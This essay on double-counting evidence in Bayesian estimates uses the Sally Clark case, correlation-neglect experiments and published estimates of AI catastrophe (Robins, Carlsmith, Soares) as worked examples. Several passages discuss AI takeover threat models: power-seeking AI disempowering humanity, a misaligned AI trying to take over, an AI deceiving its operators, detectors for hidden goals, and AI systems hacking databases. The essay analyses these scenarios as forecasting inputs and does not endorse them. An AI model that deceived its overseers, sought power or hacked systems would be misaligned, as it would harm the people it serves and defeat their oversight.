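The 1 in 8,543 was itself misleading. It was the cot death rate for families in which nobody smoked, somebody earned a wage and the mother was over 26. Those advantages make cot death less likely, but they presumably also make a mother less likely to kill her children. A Bayes factor needs both probabilities, and the court heard a number only for cot death. The Royal Statistical Society protested in 2001 that the 1 in 73 million had no statistical basis. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had failed to disclose test results.

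Rootclaim is a company that applies Bayes' theorem to disputed questions. Its founder, Saar Wilf, bet $100,000 that the virus behind Covid-19 came from a laboratory. Peter Miller took the bet and argued that it had spread from animals at a market in Wuhan. Both judges of their debate ruled for Miller in early 2024. Each man had multiplied Bayes factors for many pieces of evidence, and their totals differed by a factor of more than 10²⁰. At one point Miller gave a factor of at least 10²⁰ for the genetic evidence alone, apparently to show how easy it is to produce such numbers.

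Long products like these go wrong when a single explanation could account for several of the items. Many early patients had links to the market, others lived near it, and investigators found traces of the virus on its stalls. Someone who gives each of these facts a factor of 10 in favour of the market gets a combined factor of 1,000. But if the virus leaked from a laboratory and an infected person carried it into a crowded market, all three facts might well have followed. If a leak had a 5% chance of leading to all of this, the three facts together can't have a factor above 20.

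The case for a leak has the same weakness. The virus has a feature called a furin cleavage site, which helps it to enter human cells. Its presence, its absence from the closest known relatives and its unusual genetic spelling may look like three clues to engineering, but one chance insertion in nature could account for them all. (The numbers here are invented and don't settle where the virus came from.)

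Suppose that, if the claim is false, there is a probability q that some single cause makes all the evidence as likely as it would be if the claim were true. Then the joint Bayes factor can't exceed 1/q, however many pieces of evidence there are. A joint Bayes factor of a billion therefore implies that the probability of such a cause is at most one in a billion.

Naive Bayes classifiers make this mistake by design. They sort emails or patients by multiplying a Bayes factor for every word or symptom as if they were independent. *Integrating dependent evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2018) mentions medicine as a field where this can dangerously overweight evidence. Suppose fever, chills and sweating are each four times as common with an infection as without one. Starting from even odds, the classifier multiplies the three factors and gets a 98% probability of infection. If the chills and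 sweating merely accompany the fever and add no further evidence, the right answer is 80%. The classifier may still be useful for sorting, since both figures favor infection, but the error matters in a p(doom) estimate because people want the number itself.

### How people handle shared sources

Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for the failure to allow for overlapping information. Enke and Zimmermann (2013), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid people to guess how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers produced noisy estimates, which in one round were 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group saw all four estimates, which average 7.75. A second group saw the 12 and then three reports that each averaged the 12 with one of the other numbers: 10.5, 11 and 6. This group knew how the reports were made, so they could recover the original estimates, for example by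 working out that 6 is the average of 12 and 0.

Anyone in the second group who simply averaged the four numbers on the screen would say 9.88, because the 12 has gone into all of them. The median answers were 7.95 in the first group and 9.2 in the second. (The true number was 10, so in that round the mistake happened to help.)

In the published version, with 47 people in each condition, Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0 for fully correcting for the overlap to 1 for not correcting at all. The median was 0.68 for people with overlapping reports and 0.05 for the others. Tripling the stakes made almost no difference, but simplifying the task lowered the median to 0.00. So most people can correct for an overlap when the problem is small enough, and a reader is more likely to manage it with two papers than with forty.

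Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, split 240 people into three groups and gave them invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. The first group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic one. The second read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic one. The third read the same number of each, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. On a 100-point scale, confidence in the economy was 15 points higher in the second group than in the first, and 13 points higher in the third group than in the first, though most people could remember which experts the articles had cited.

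The third group's response could be defended, since four journalists might all go to the same expert because she is unusually good. Yousif and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with essays by students, who could hardly have checked the claims, and got increases of 12 and 11 points. In another version, half the participants said beforehand that separate sources were more believable. Among them, the increases were 20 points for separate sources and 14 for a single one. That difference was not statistically significant in a sample of that size, but these participants may really have given the single source less weight.

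The illusion mostly disappeared when the question was whether a bear had appeared at a school. Reports from four students who had each seen it raised confidence by 23 points, while four reports that traced back to one student raised it by only 4. People evidently understand that repeating an eyewitness's report adds no evidence. They seem to forget this when the sources offer judgements about something nobody can observe directly, such as the economy, and forecasts about AI are much closer to that case.

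In several experiments, people noticed that pieces of evidence were dependent but didn't allow for it in their conclusions. Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024), in *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, described two doctors or two forensic investigators to 80 people. People rated the dependence between the two experts at 46 out of 100 when the second had read the first one's report and at 11 when he hadn't, but their final probabilities were about the same in both cases. In an experiment with 465 people, Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, found that most preferred to hear from a fire investigator who hadn't seen his colleague's report, but didn't change their minds more after hearing from him than from one who had.

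Neglecting a shared source doesn't always cause a large error. In *Shared Evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2019), 196 people estimated the probability of a disease from laboratory reports, and their estimates didn't depend on whether two technicians had examined the same cell sample or different ones. But with the error rates in that experiment, the correct probability after two positive reports was 85% for a shared sample and 89% for separate samples. The degree of neglect also varies by task. In the perceptual task in *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments*, people seem to have underestimated the correlation only slightly.

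A bias that depends on what people want to hear would do more harm to a debate about AI than one that does not. *Motivated mislearning* (2024) reports some evidence that people overlook the overlap between signals they like. An optimist might then notice that ten alarming papers shared a scenario but miss that ten reassuring papers also shared one, and a pessimist might do the reverse. Anyone who discounts one set of papers for sharing a source should check the other set for the same problem.

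### When a dependent source is worth more

Discounting every dependent source would also be a mistake. In the 2018 experiment by Pilditch and colleagues, two experts, Bailey and Campbell, investigate whether a plane crash was sabotage. The prior probability of sabotage is 50%, and each expert working alone is wrong 20% of the time. Suppose Bailey reads Campbell's report before writing her own, which halves her error rate to 10% if he is right and doubles it to 40% if he is wrong.

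| What you have heard | Bailey worked alone | Bailey had read Campbell's report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bailey says sabotage | 80% | 84% |
| Both say sabotage | 94% | 90% |
| Bailey says sabotage, Campbell says not | 50% | 60% |

The middle row is the familiar case. In the first row, Bailey's report is worth more if she has read Campbell's, because her report then includes some of what he knows. In the last row, she knew what a colleague who is usually right had concluded and still disagreed, so she probably had a good reason.

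Few of the 200 participants saw this. The experimenters used each participant's own estimates of how Campbell's report would change Bailey's error rate to work out which version of the story that person should find more convincing. When only Bailey had reported, 34% chose correctly, and when the experts disagreed, 36% did. Guessing among the three possible answers would have been right 33% of the time.

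Likewise, if an AI safety team has read a rival's reassuring report, taken it seriously and still warns of danger, its warning deserves more weight against that report than a warning from a team that never saw it. The same is true of a team that has read the alarming papers and still concludes that the models are safe.

Pilditch and colleagues explain that repeating a test with one instrument can also give stronger evidence than using two, if nobody knows whether the instrument works. Suppose a new detector for hidden goals in AI models has only a 20% chance of working. A working detector is always right, while a broken one flags 20% of models at random. Two flags from two unrelated detectors have a joint Bayes factor of about 5, but two flags from one detector, run twice on the same model, have a factor of about 7. The second flag is also evidence that the detector works, because a broken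 one would flag the model twice only 4% of the time. This holds only if a broken detector errs at random on each run. If it makes the same mistake every time it sees the same model, the second flag adds no evidence.

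## Finding evidence that has been counted twice

Two papers that share a test scenario overlap only in part, so the second usually still adds some evidence. An estimate can also count exactly the same fact twice under different names. An estimator may include a fact in the prior and then update on it as if it were new, or may let it shape their own view and then update on the opinion of an expert who read the same papers. Estimators wouldn't knowingly apply one Bayes factor twice, but they can miss the repetition because the fact seldom looks the same the second time.

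### Facts already in the prior

A researcher says there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will be very hard to align, "given how today's models behave". She then reads a paper about how today's models behave and applies a Bayes factor of 3, which raises her estimate to 43%. If she already knew the paper's results when she chose the 20%, she should have stayed at 20%. To check, she can work out when she chose that prior, list what she knew then, and ask what probability she would have given without knowing those results. If the answer is about 8%, her 20% already includes the factor of 3.

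News that a person already expected is harder to spot. In an essay on "predictable updating", Carlsmith argues that people who can foresee being more worried once they see advanced AI up close should be more worried now. His argument rests on the rule that a person's current credence must equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose a forecaster's p(doom) is 10%, and she thinks there is an 80% chance of a serious incident within two years in which an AI deceives its operators. If she also says that the incident would raise her p(doom) to 20%, she has contradicted herself, because 80% × 20% is 16%, which is more than 10%. She could consistently say 12% if two years without an incident would lower her p(doom) to 2%.

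By the same rule, someone whose p(doom) is 1% can put at most a 2% chance on it ever reaching 50%. The rule also applies to pessimists. If a person is 90% sure that her p(doom) will have fallen to 30% in ten years, she can't justify one above 37% today, even if she would be certain of catastrophe in the other 10% of cases.

### Facts an expert has already used

Alice, Bob and Carol each start by giving a 50% chance that people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at all significant cognitive tasks, within 20 years. They read the same literature, which justifies a Bayes factor of 3 and so raises the probability to 75%. Alice stops there. Bob notices that Alice agrees with him, counts her opinion as another factor of 3, and ends at 90%. Carol comes last and treats both of their opinions as further sources. She multiplies her own 3 by Alice's 3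 and Bob's 9, which gives 81, and ends at 99%, although the literature still supports only 75%.

As with the two friends who heard one weather forecast, Alice's agreement can only make Bob surer that he read the papers correctly.

Double counting also distorts a group's estimates when everyone has new evidence. Suppose the group starts at even odds and Alice's evidence favours early AGI by a factor of 3. Bob, Carol and Dan then each find separate evidence against it, also worth a factor of 3. The correct odds are 1 to 9, or 10%. But if each person multiplies in the odds stated by everyone who spoke earlier, Dan counts Alice's evidence four times, Bob's twice, and Carol's and his own once each. He ends at 50%, because the repeated counting makes Alice's one misleading result cancel the three good ones that followed.

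You can check for double counting by asking what the expert knows that you don't. If you both began with the same prior and your evidence is independent of hers, the Bayes factor for her opinion is her final odds divided by her starting odds. If she started at 1% and ended at 0.12%, the factor is about 0.12. An expert who started at 0.12% and heard nothing to change her mind would report the same probability, but it would only be her prior, with a Bayes factor of 1.

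Expert sources can also rely on each other or share a contributor. Someone might cite *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and the forecasting group Samotsvety as two separate reasons for concern, but Eli Lifland co-wrote the scenario and has co-led the group. A quick check is to ask whether one source would have reached the opposite conclusion if the other had.

### The eleven claims

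Liam Robins, then a mathematics student, published an estimate with enough detail to audit in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025). He used the "Doom Train", a list by Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. Its eleven "stops" are claims that, if true, would each be a reason to doubt that AI will lead to doom. Robins assigned probabilities to most of the claims and later revised four of them.

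| Claim | 12 June 2025 | 23 June 2025 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. AGI isn't coming soon (by 2040) | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| 2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3. AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4. Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| 5. AI development is safe enough to stop a rogue AI | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 6. Capabilities will rise at a manageable pace | merged with 5 | merged with 5 | merged with 5 |
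| 7. AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 8. People can solve superalignment (aligning superintelligent AI) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 9. Once they solve it, we'll have peace | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10. Unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 11. AI doomerism is bad epistemology | no number | no number | no number |
| Probability of doom from the claims | 30.6% | 37.5% | 42.2% |

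Robins's totals fit a tree with two routes to doom rather than a single chain of claims. Multiplying the chances that each claim is false would give only 3.7% for the first column. The first route, with a probability of about 18%, is that a misaligned AI tries to take over, nobody stops it and it doesn't spare us. The second, which adds about 12%, is that the AI poses no threat of its own but peace doesn't follow, perhaps because a dictator controls the AI. Including this second route widens the outcome, because a dictatorship needn't kill everyone, while Robins concludes by describing doom as the death of you and everybody you love.

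The middle column shows why his later post gives his 2025 figures as 37.5% and 3.38%, not 30.63% and 2.76%. He updated the first post on his own site eleven days later, but the Effective Altruism Forum version still has the original numbers. He told Shapira in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* that Anthropic's paper on "agentic misalignment" had persuaded him to lower the chance that AI will be aligned by default from 40% to 15%. This is one of three parts of claim 7, which therefore fell from 50% to 25%.

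That is a large drop for one paper. Two earlier papers on misbehaving models, one of them also from Anthropic, had already helped to lower his credence from about 60% to 40% over the previous year. Suppose that before reading the third, he had thought a bad result was 70% likely. For his credence after reading it to average 40% across the possible results, a good result would have had to raise it to 98%. If one clean test wouldn't have made him nearly certain of alignment, then either he had thought a bad result was less likely than 70% or he lowered his credence too much.

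There may also be a double count among the claims themselves. An AI that is good because it is intelligent is presumably also aligned by default, so part of the 30% for claim 4 may be in the 40% for default alignment as well. If the 40% contains all of it, the June total should be about 37%, not 30.6%. (If Robins chose the 40% on the supposition that claim 4 is false, the original total stands.)

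One fact can legitimately inform two claims. In 2026, Robins treated incidents of AI systems hacking databases as evidence against claim 4, because the systems knew the hacking was wrong, and as evidence for claim 5, because the incidents prompted companies and governments to act. The incidents bear on each claim for a different reason, so both uses belong in the calculation.

### The three adjustments

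Robins felt he should then allow for considerations outside the eleven claims, and multiplied the 30.63% by three "Bayes factors":

- 0.75, because past predictions of humanity's doom have all failed
- 0.2, because superforecasters put the risk far lower than he did
- 0.6, because AI developers and senior government officials seemed calm

The result was 2.76%. The most obvious mistake is that he multiplied a probability by the Bayes factors, which should multiply odds. His odds were 0.3063/0.6937, or 0.44, and multiplying them by all three factors gives 0.040, a probability of 3.8%. The error would have been much worse from a higher starting probability. The three factors multiply to 0.09, so his method can't produce a figure above 9%. A reader who was 99% sure of doom based on the eleven claims would end at 9% with his method, but at 90% if she multiplied the odds.

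The second problem is that Robins may be counting some evidence twice. Superforecasters are known for starting from base rates, and "people have often predicted the end of the world and been wrong" is the sort of base rate they would use. They could also see that AI companies were pressing ahead. If their low figure already reflects either fact, Robins shouldn't apply a separate factor for it.

| Factors applied to the odds | Probability of doom |
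| --- | --- |
| All three | 3.8% |
| Superforecasters and calm insiders | 5.0% |
| Superforecasters only | 8.1% |
| None | 30.6% |

The first factor is doubtful even without the overlap. Shapira asked Robins to imagine a world where humanity dies out in 2027 and one where it survives much longer. In 2025, people in both worlds would see that humanity had never gone extinct, so that observation isn't evidence for either one over the other. Robins agreed that he shouldn't have called it a Bayes factor. Failed predictions of smaller disasters are better evidence, because people would still have been around to record a predicted famine or worldwide dictatorship if it had happened. These failures show that people who predict catastrophes tend to exaggerate, though how far this applies to AI researchers is debatable.

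### Why a disagreement is not a Bayes factor

A deeper problem with the 0.2 is that a Bayes factor doesn't move an estimate towards a particular opinion. Robins reasoned that if he and the superforecasters were far apart, somebody was wrong, and it was probably him. That is a good reason to move towards their estimate. But had the eleven claims given him 0.1%, just below the superforecasters' 0.12%, the same factor would have taken him down to 0.02%, further from their estimate.

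A Bayes factor of 0.2 means that superforecasters would be five times as likely to give such a low figure if humanity were safe as if it were doomed. This would require them to see signs of danger that others miss. If a doomed world and a safe one looked much the same in 2023, the superforecasters would have given roughly the same answer in both, and the factor would be close to 1.

The 0.12% is also a poor guide to what superforecasters in general believe, because the study recruited the people who gave it for their scepticism. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a study of 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the "concerned" group, all experts in the field, gave 20%.

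If insiders' calm is evidence of safety, their alarm has to be evidence of danger, an implication that Robins didn't follow up. If there was a 90% chance that insiders would seem calm if humanity was safe, the factor of 0.6 for calm means there was a 54% chance that they would seem calm if it was doomed. The chance of alarm is then 10% if humanity is safe and 46% if it is doomed, so alarm has a Bayes factor of 4.6. With a 50% chance of calm in the safe case, the factor for alarm would be 1.4.

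Insiders did become alarmed over the next year. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, mentions the warnings from Amodei and a statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. He responded by dropping the factor, which is the same as setting it to 1. He could defend this by saying insiders' public mood was never informative, and he does now think many of them would carry on even if they believed in the danger. But that would mean the 0.6 was wrong from the start. Anyone who still accepts the 0.6 should now raise their estimate.

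Choosing three factors that all point downwards is a further source of bias. Shapira told Robins that with a little brainstorming they could find others to push the number back up, and offered surveys in which people working in AI gave a median p(doom) above 10%. During their conversation Robins weakened his factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which took him from 3% to 8%. (Applied to the odds, they give 12%.)

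Robins's final figure fell in the middle of the 1–5% range he had believed beforehand, and he told Shapira that his intuitive estimate was also 3%. He explained that his intuition was low because he had already been thinking about the same considerations, so the agreement adds no support. A direct judgement is a useful check on a calculation only if the estimator knows what went into the judgement.

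### The revision

A year later Robins called his method of adjustment "completely wrong". The eleven claims now gave him 42.2%. He dropped the first and third factors, and for superforecasters he used a weighted average with 60% of the weight on their figure and 40% on his own:

60% × 0.88% + 40% × 42.22% = 17.4%

He describes the 60% as less than the 80% he gave superforecasters in 2025, which shows that the earlier 0.2, which he called a Bayes factor, was really an averaging weight. Multiplying a probability by 0.2 is the same as averaging it with zero and giving the zero 80% of the weight, so he had in effect rounded the superforecasters' estimate down to zero.

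Most of the rise from 3.38% to 17.4% comes from this change of method. The old three factors would have reduced 42.2% to only 3.8%.

The 0.88% is the superforecasters' median probability of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2050, from a survey in May and June 2026. Robins also reports their medians of 0.1% for 2030 and 2.4% for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. The Institute's summary gives medians for AI experts on this question but not for superforecasters, so the 0.88% depends on Robins's account of the survey.

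The survey's outcome is broader than Robins's because it includes disasters that kill a fifth of humanity without causing extinction. It is also narrower because it excludes a permanent dictatorship that kills nobody, which is part of his second route to doom. That route contributes about 9 of his 42 percentage points, so he can't treat the 0.88% as an upper limit on the probability superforecasters would give to doom in his sense. If he meant only extinction, he would need a smaller number. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters gave extinction a fifth of the probability they gave the wider catastrophe, and the same ratio would give about 0.18% here.

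### Two ways to average

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one. Robins used linear pooling, which averages the probabilities themselves. The main alternative is log-odds pooling, a weighted version of the geometric mean of odds that Froolow used. His odds are 0.731 and the superforecasters' are 0.00888, so with the same weights

pooled odds = 0.731^0.4 × 0.00888^0.6 = 0.052

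That is a probability of 4.9%, less than a third of 17.4%. The next table keeps his 42.2% and his weights, and changes only the figure he defers to. The experts' 2% comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Their 5% is conditional on AI being able to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Figure with 60% of the weight | Linear pooling | Log-odds pooling |
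| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, by 2050: 0.88% | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100: 2.4% | 18.3% | 8.7% |
| Experts, by 2050: 2% | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| Experts, by 2050, if progress is rapid: 5% | 19.9% | 13.1% |

The linear results hardly change, because nearly all of each total is Robins's own 42.2% multiplied by 0.4. He gives the superforecasters most of the weight, but their number makes almost no difference. Even if they had said zero, his estimate would be 16.9%.

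As with the dangerous world and the safe one, the laws of probability require linear pooling if the weights are credences about whom to trust. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that the superforecasters are reliable on this subject, and who would otherwise estimate 42.2%, should estimate 17.4%. Robins reasons in much this way when he says he should defer almost completely if the superforecasters are well calibrated and much less if they tend to neglect AI risk. Linear pooling also keeps totals consistent. If everyone splits doom into extinction and dictatorship, the averages for the two parts add up to the average for the whole, which isn't generally true when averaging log-odds.

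Log-odds pooling makes more sense if both parties have seen the same evidence and each has judged its strength with some error. Evidence adds up on the log-odds scale, so that is the natural scale for averaging their judgments.

Log-odds pooling also handles new evidence more simply. If an experiment triples everyone's odds of doom, Robins gets the same result whether he averages before or after the update. With linear pooling, updating the 17.4% average gives 39%, but updating both opinions and then averaging gives 29%. The 39% is right if the weights are credences about whom to trust, because an alarming result is evidence in favour of whoever was more worried. Robins was, so the weight on his own opinion should rise from 40% to about 55%.

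The drawback of log-odds pooling is that one extreme estimate can dominate the result. If the superforecasters had said one in a million, the pooled figure would be 0.02%, even with 40% of the weight on a person who says 42%.

Robins's explanation treats the superforecasters as people who may or may not be reliable, so linear pooling suits it better, and 17.4% is a reasonable result of his inputs. A reader who thinks the two sides are judging the same evidence with different errors has good grounds for preferring 4.9%. Anyone who quotes either figure should also state the pooling rule.

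Averaging does much less harm than multiplication when opinions rest on overlapping evidence. If Alice and Bob have read the same papers and are both at 75%, either kind of average gives 75%, while multiplying their Bayes factors gives 90%. The drawback is that averaging still gives 75% when they have read entirely different papers and 90% would be right.

### How much weight to give superforecasters

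Robins admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary. The evidence about superforecasters' accuracy is mixed. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did in July of that year. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics that had been settled by mid-2025.

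These records can also overlap. The Olympiad forecast seems to come from that same tournament, so someone who marks superforecasters down for both the Olympiad and their tournament score on AI would count one miss twice.

They are also records of predicting how fast AI improves, and somebody can be wrong about that and right about how dangerous the result will be. Robins already has his own view of the speed of progress, since he is 95% sure that AGI will exist by 2040. He would do better to ask superforecasters for the chance of catastrophe given rapid progress, and defer to them only on that. This could matter a lot, because the experts' median for 2050 was 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

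### Keeping a ledger

An estimator can catch most double counts by writing one line for each number, listing the facts behind it and every other place they appear. A ledger for Robins's first estimate might look like this.

| Number | What it relies on | Where else that appears | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30%: intelligence yields moral goodness | philosophical arguments | the 40% for default alignment | estimate the 40% supposing that this claim is false |
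| 40%: AI is aligned by default | tests of current models | Robins's earlier drop from 60% | count only tests published since that drop |
| 20%: developers could stop a rogue AI | developers don't want to die | the factor of 0.6 | ask what the 0.6 adds |
| Factor of 0.75 | failed predictions of doom | probably the superforecasters' base rates | drop it, or weaken the 0.2 |
| Factor of 0.2 | superforecasters' reading of public evidence | the 0.75, the 0.6 and the eleven claims | replace it with an average |
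| Factor of 0.6 | insiders seem calm and don't want to die | the 20%, and perhaps the 0.2 | estimate it given both |
| Intuition of 3% | all of the above | every line | don't count it as confirmation |

When a fact appears on two lines, the estimator can measure its total effect by setting it aside and revising every number that depends on it. In the first post, for example, Robins uses the belief that developers don't want to die to argue that companies would fight a rogue AI once they noticed one, and later to argue that they would have stopped already if they saw a serious danger. Suppose that without this belief he would have put claim 5 at 10% instead of 20%, and would have had no reason to apply the 0.6 factor. Applying the other two factors to the odds gives 6.9%, compared with 3.8% when he uses the belief in both places. The belief has nearly halved the odds of doom, and he can ask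 whether he would have given it that much weight if he had considered it only once.

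## Checking published estimates of AI catastrophe

Robins showed enough of his working for readers to find the mistakes in it. Among estimates that multiply the probabilities of successive stages, Carlsmith's has still received the most public criticism. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization he worked for, collected a dozen reviews from people who gave their own probabilities for his six premises. It later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to have 21 superforecasters do the same.

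### Carlsmith's six premises

Each premise in the table is conditional on the ones above it. The superforecasters' figures are medians from May 2023. The reviewers included Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the philosopher David Thorstad.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. People can build AI that plans strategically and beats the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
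| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Versions that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
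| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Total they gave | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

Carlsmith conditions his numbers on the earlier premises. He puts premise 4 as high as 65% because, if safe systems are much harder to build and the incentives are strong, somebody is probably deploying unsafe ones. The other 35% comes mainly from the hope that smaller failures will have alarmed people into acting. It is harder to tell whether he conditioned enough.

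He also admits that catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false. For example, somebody might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. He therefore calls the product a lower bound and would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases. Omitting them is a fault in the estimate, but by his account it makes the 5% only slightly too low.

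The three-claim version in Carlsmith's appendix lets us test whether the number of stages affected his answer. Any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three claims, so the three-claim version can't be less probable. But he puts it at 4.55%, and the six-premise version at 5.14%. He could remove the inconsistency by raising the 20% for the last of the three claims to at least 22.6%. It is small, and he says that differences of this size are noise. The more useful result is that halving the number of stages didn't raise the total, which it should have done if he had been underestimating the probability of every stage. It's a weak test, though, because he had tried to make the two versions agree.

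### The reviewers and the superforecasters

The reviewers' totals range from Thorstad's 0.00002% (about one in 4.5 million) to over 77%, with a median of about 3%. Most of the difference between Thorstad's total and Carlsmith's comes from premises 3 and 5.

Thorstad's 0.5% for premise 5 looks badly conditioned. It applies to a world in which premise 3, which he gave a 0.1% chance, has turned out to be true, and AI systems have then done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. Someone in that world should suspect that their reasons for doubting the danger were wrong. But even with Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5, Thorstad's total would be only 0.002%, so his 0.1% for premise 3 matters more.

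Thorstad's recent paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) suggests why he is so sceptical. It examines the claim that agents with almost any goal will tend to seek power because power helps them achieve it. He argues that none of the leading defences establishes this claim in a form strong enough to support the case for catastrophe. If he is right, nobody should treat the claim as proved, but it could still be fairly likely, so a figure as low as one in a thousand needs a further argument. If he allowed a 1% chance that his reasoning was flawed, and put the risk at 5% in that case, his total would be at least 0.05%, more than 2,000 times the figure he gave.

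The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. For the last three, they gave 0.5% and he gave 25%. They expect people to build the dangerous systems but contain them. They also doubt that a permanent loss of human power would count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers that largely a question of ethics and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. With his 95% for premise 6, their product for all six premises would be 0.5%.

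The forecasters' direct estimate of the overall probability, 1%, is five times the product of their median estimates for each stage. The gap may reflect the multiple-stage fallacy, but it may also arise because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' own products. For example, suppose three people give two stages 10% and 90%, 90% and 10%, and 50% and 50%. The median for each stage is 50%, so the product of the medians is 25%, but the median of the three people's own products is 9%. Comparing each forecaster's direct estimate with that forecaster's own product would be a fairer test for the fallacy.

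Carlsmith says the superforecasters' estimates changed his view only a little, partly because he already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he does. He accepts that their lower numbers had to make him somewhat less worried if higher ones would have made him more worried.

### Soares's objection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gave the highest total of any reviewer. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

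Carlsmith's numbers give only limited support to the idea that he defaulted to about 50% at each stage. His six probabilities range from 40% to 95%, with a geometric mean of 61%. Reducing the six stages to three also left his total about the same, rather than moving it towards the 12.5% that three stages at 50% would give. This doesn't prove that he conditioned properly, but defaulting to 50% can't by itself explain his 5% estimate.

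Soares tried the experiment on himself. For the three-claim version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, a total of 77%. He guessed that the six-premise version would give a lower total, and his answers of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% multiply to 69%. Splitting the argument lowered his total even though he was watching for the effect, but only by about a tenth, which is far too little to explain the gap between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5%. Most of that gap comes from the last two of the three claims, to which Carlsmith gave 35% and 20%. Soares says that a gap this wide implies significant disagreement about AI itself, though he still thinks the method lowered Carlsmith's figure.

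Carlsmith replies that some outcomes do require many things to happen. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities. He thinks the skill is in dividing the argument in the right places and making any hidden cause that links the stages a separate premise. For Trump, that premise might have been that he was an unusually effective campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith suggests very fast progress, general incompetence in how governments and companies respond, or simply "Eliezer is right about stuff". He doubts there is much connection between how hard alignment is and how soon powerful AI arrives.

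Carlsmith was more open to changing premise 5. Soares argued that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably also be able to disempower humanity, because the two require similar levels of ability. Carlsmith replied that he had been thinking of revising the premise to reflect a stronger correlation. This may help explain why he later raised his total to more than 10%. Raising premises 1 and 2 to 100% would have brought the product to only 9.9%, so he probably changed at least one of the others. Doubling premise 5 to 80% would have been enough by itself, giving 10.3%.

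### Survival as the thing that needs many steps

Soares's second objection is that Carlsmith chose to split up catastrophe and could have split up survival instead. Suppose humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and the research community takes the problem seriously and is good at it. Someone trying to sound uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares uses these numbers, which aren't his own estimates, to show that the same cautious style can produce a p(doom) of 77.5%.

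Carlsmith's appendix also has a version phrased in terms of things going well. It lists events that would each save humanity, so it is the original calculation subtracted from 1 and doesn't answer this objection.

But by the standard applied to Carlsmith, Soares's three conditions aren't all required. If nobody can build dangerous AI by 2070, humanity survives to that year whether or not alignment is easy. Carlsmith gives that a 35% chance, which is more than the 22.5% chance that all three conditions hold, while Soares gives it 15%. Carlsmith adds that people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If humanity has a 30% chance of surviving when one or more of the conditions fails, its total chance is 22.5% + 77.5% × 30%, or about 46%.

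The reversal does expose a bias on both sides: such lists nearly always omit some route to the outcome, so the product is too low for whichever outcome the author split up. Carlsmith's product is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. If Soares's three conditions would be enough for survival, the 22.5% is a lower bound on the probability of survival. Someone who accepted both sets of numbers would know only that the risk was between 5% and 77.5%.

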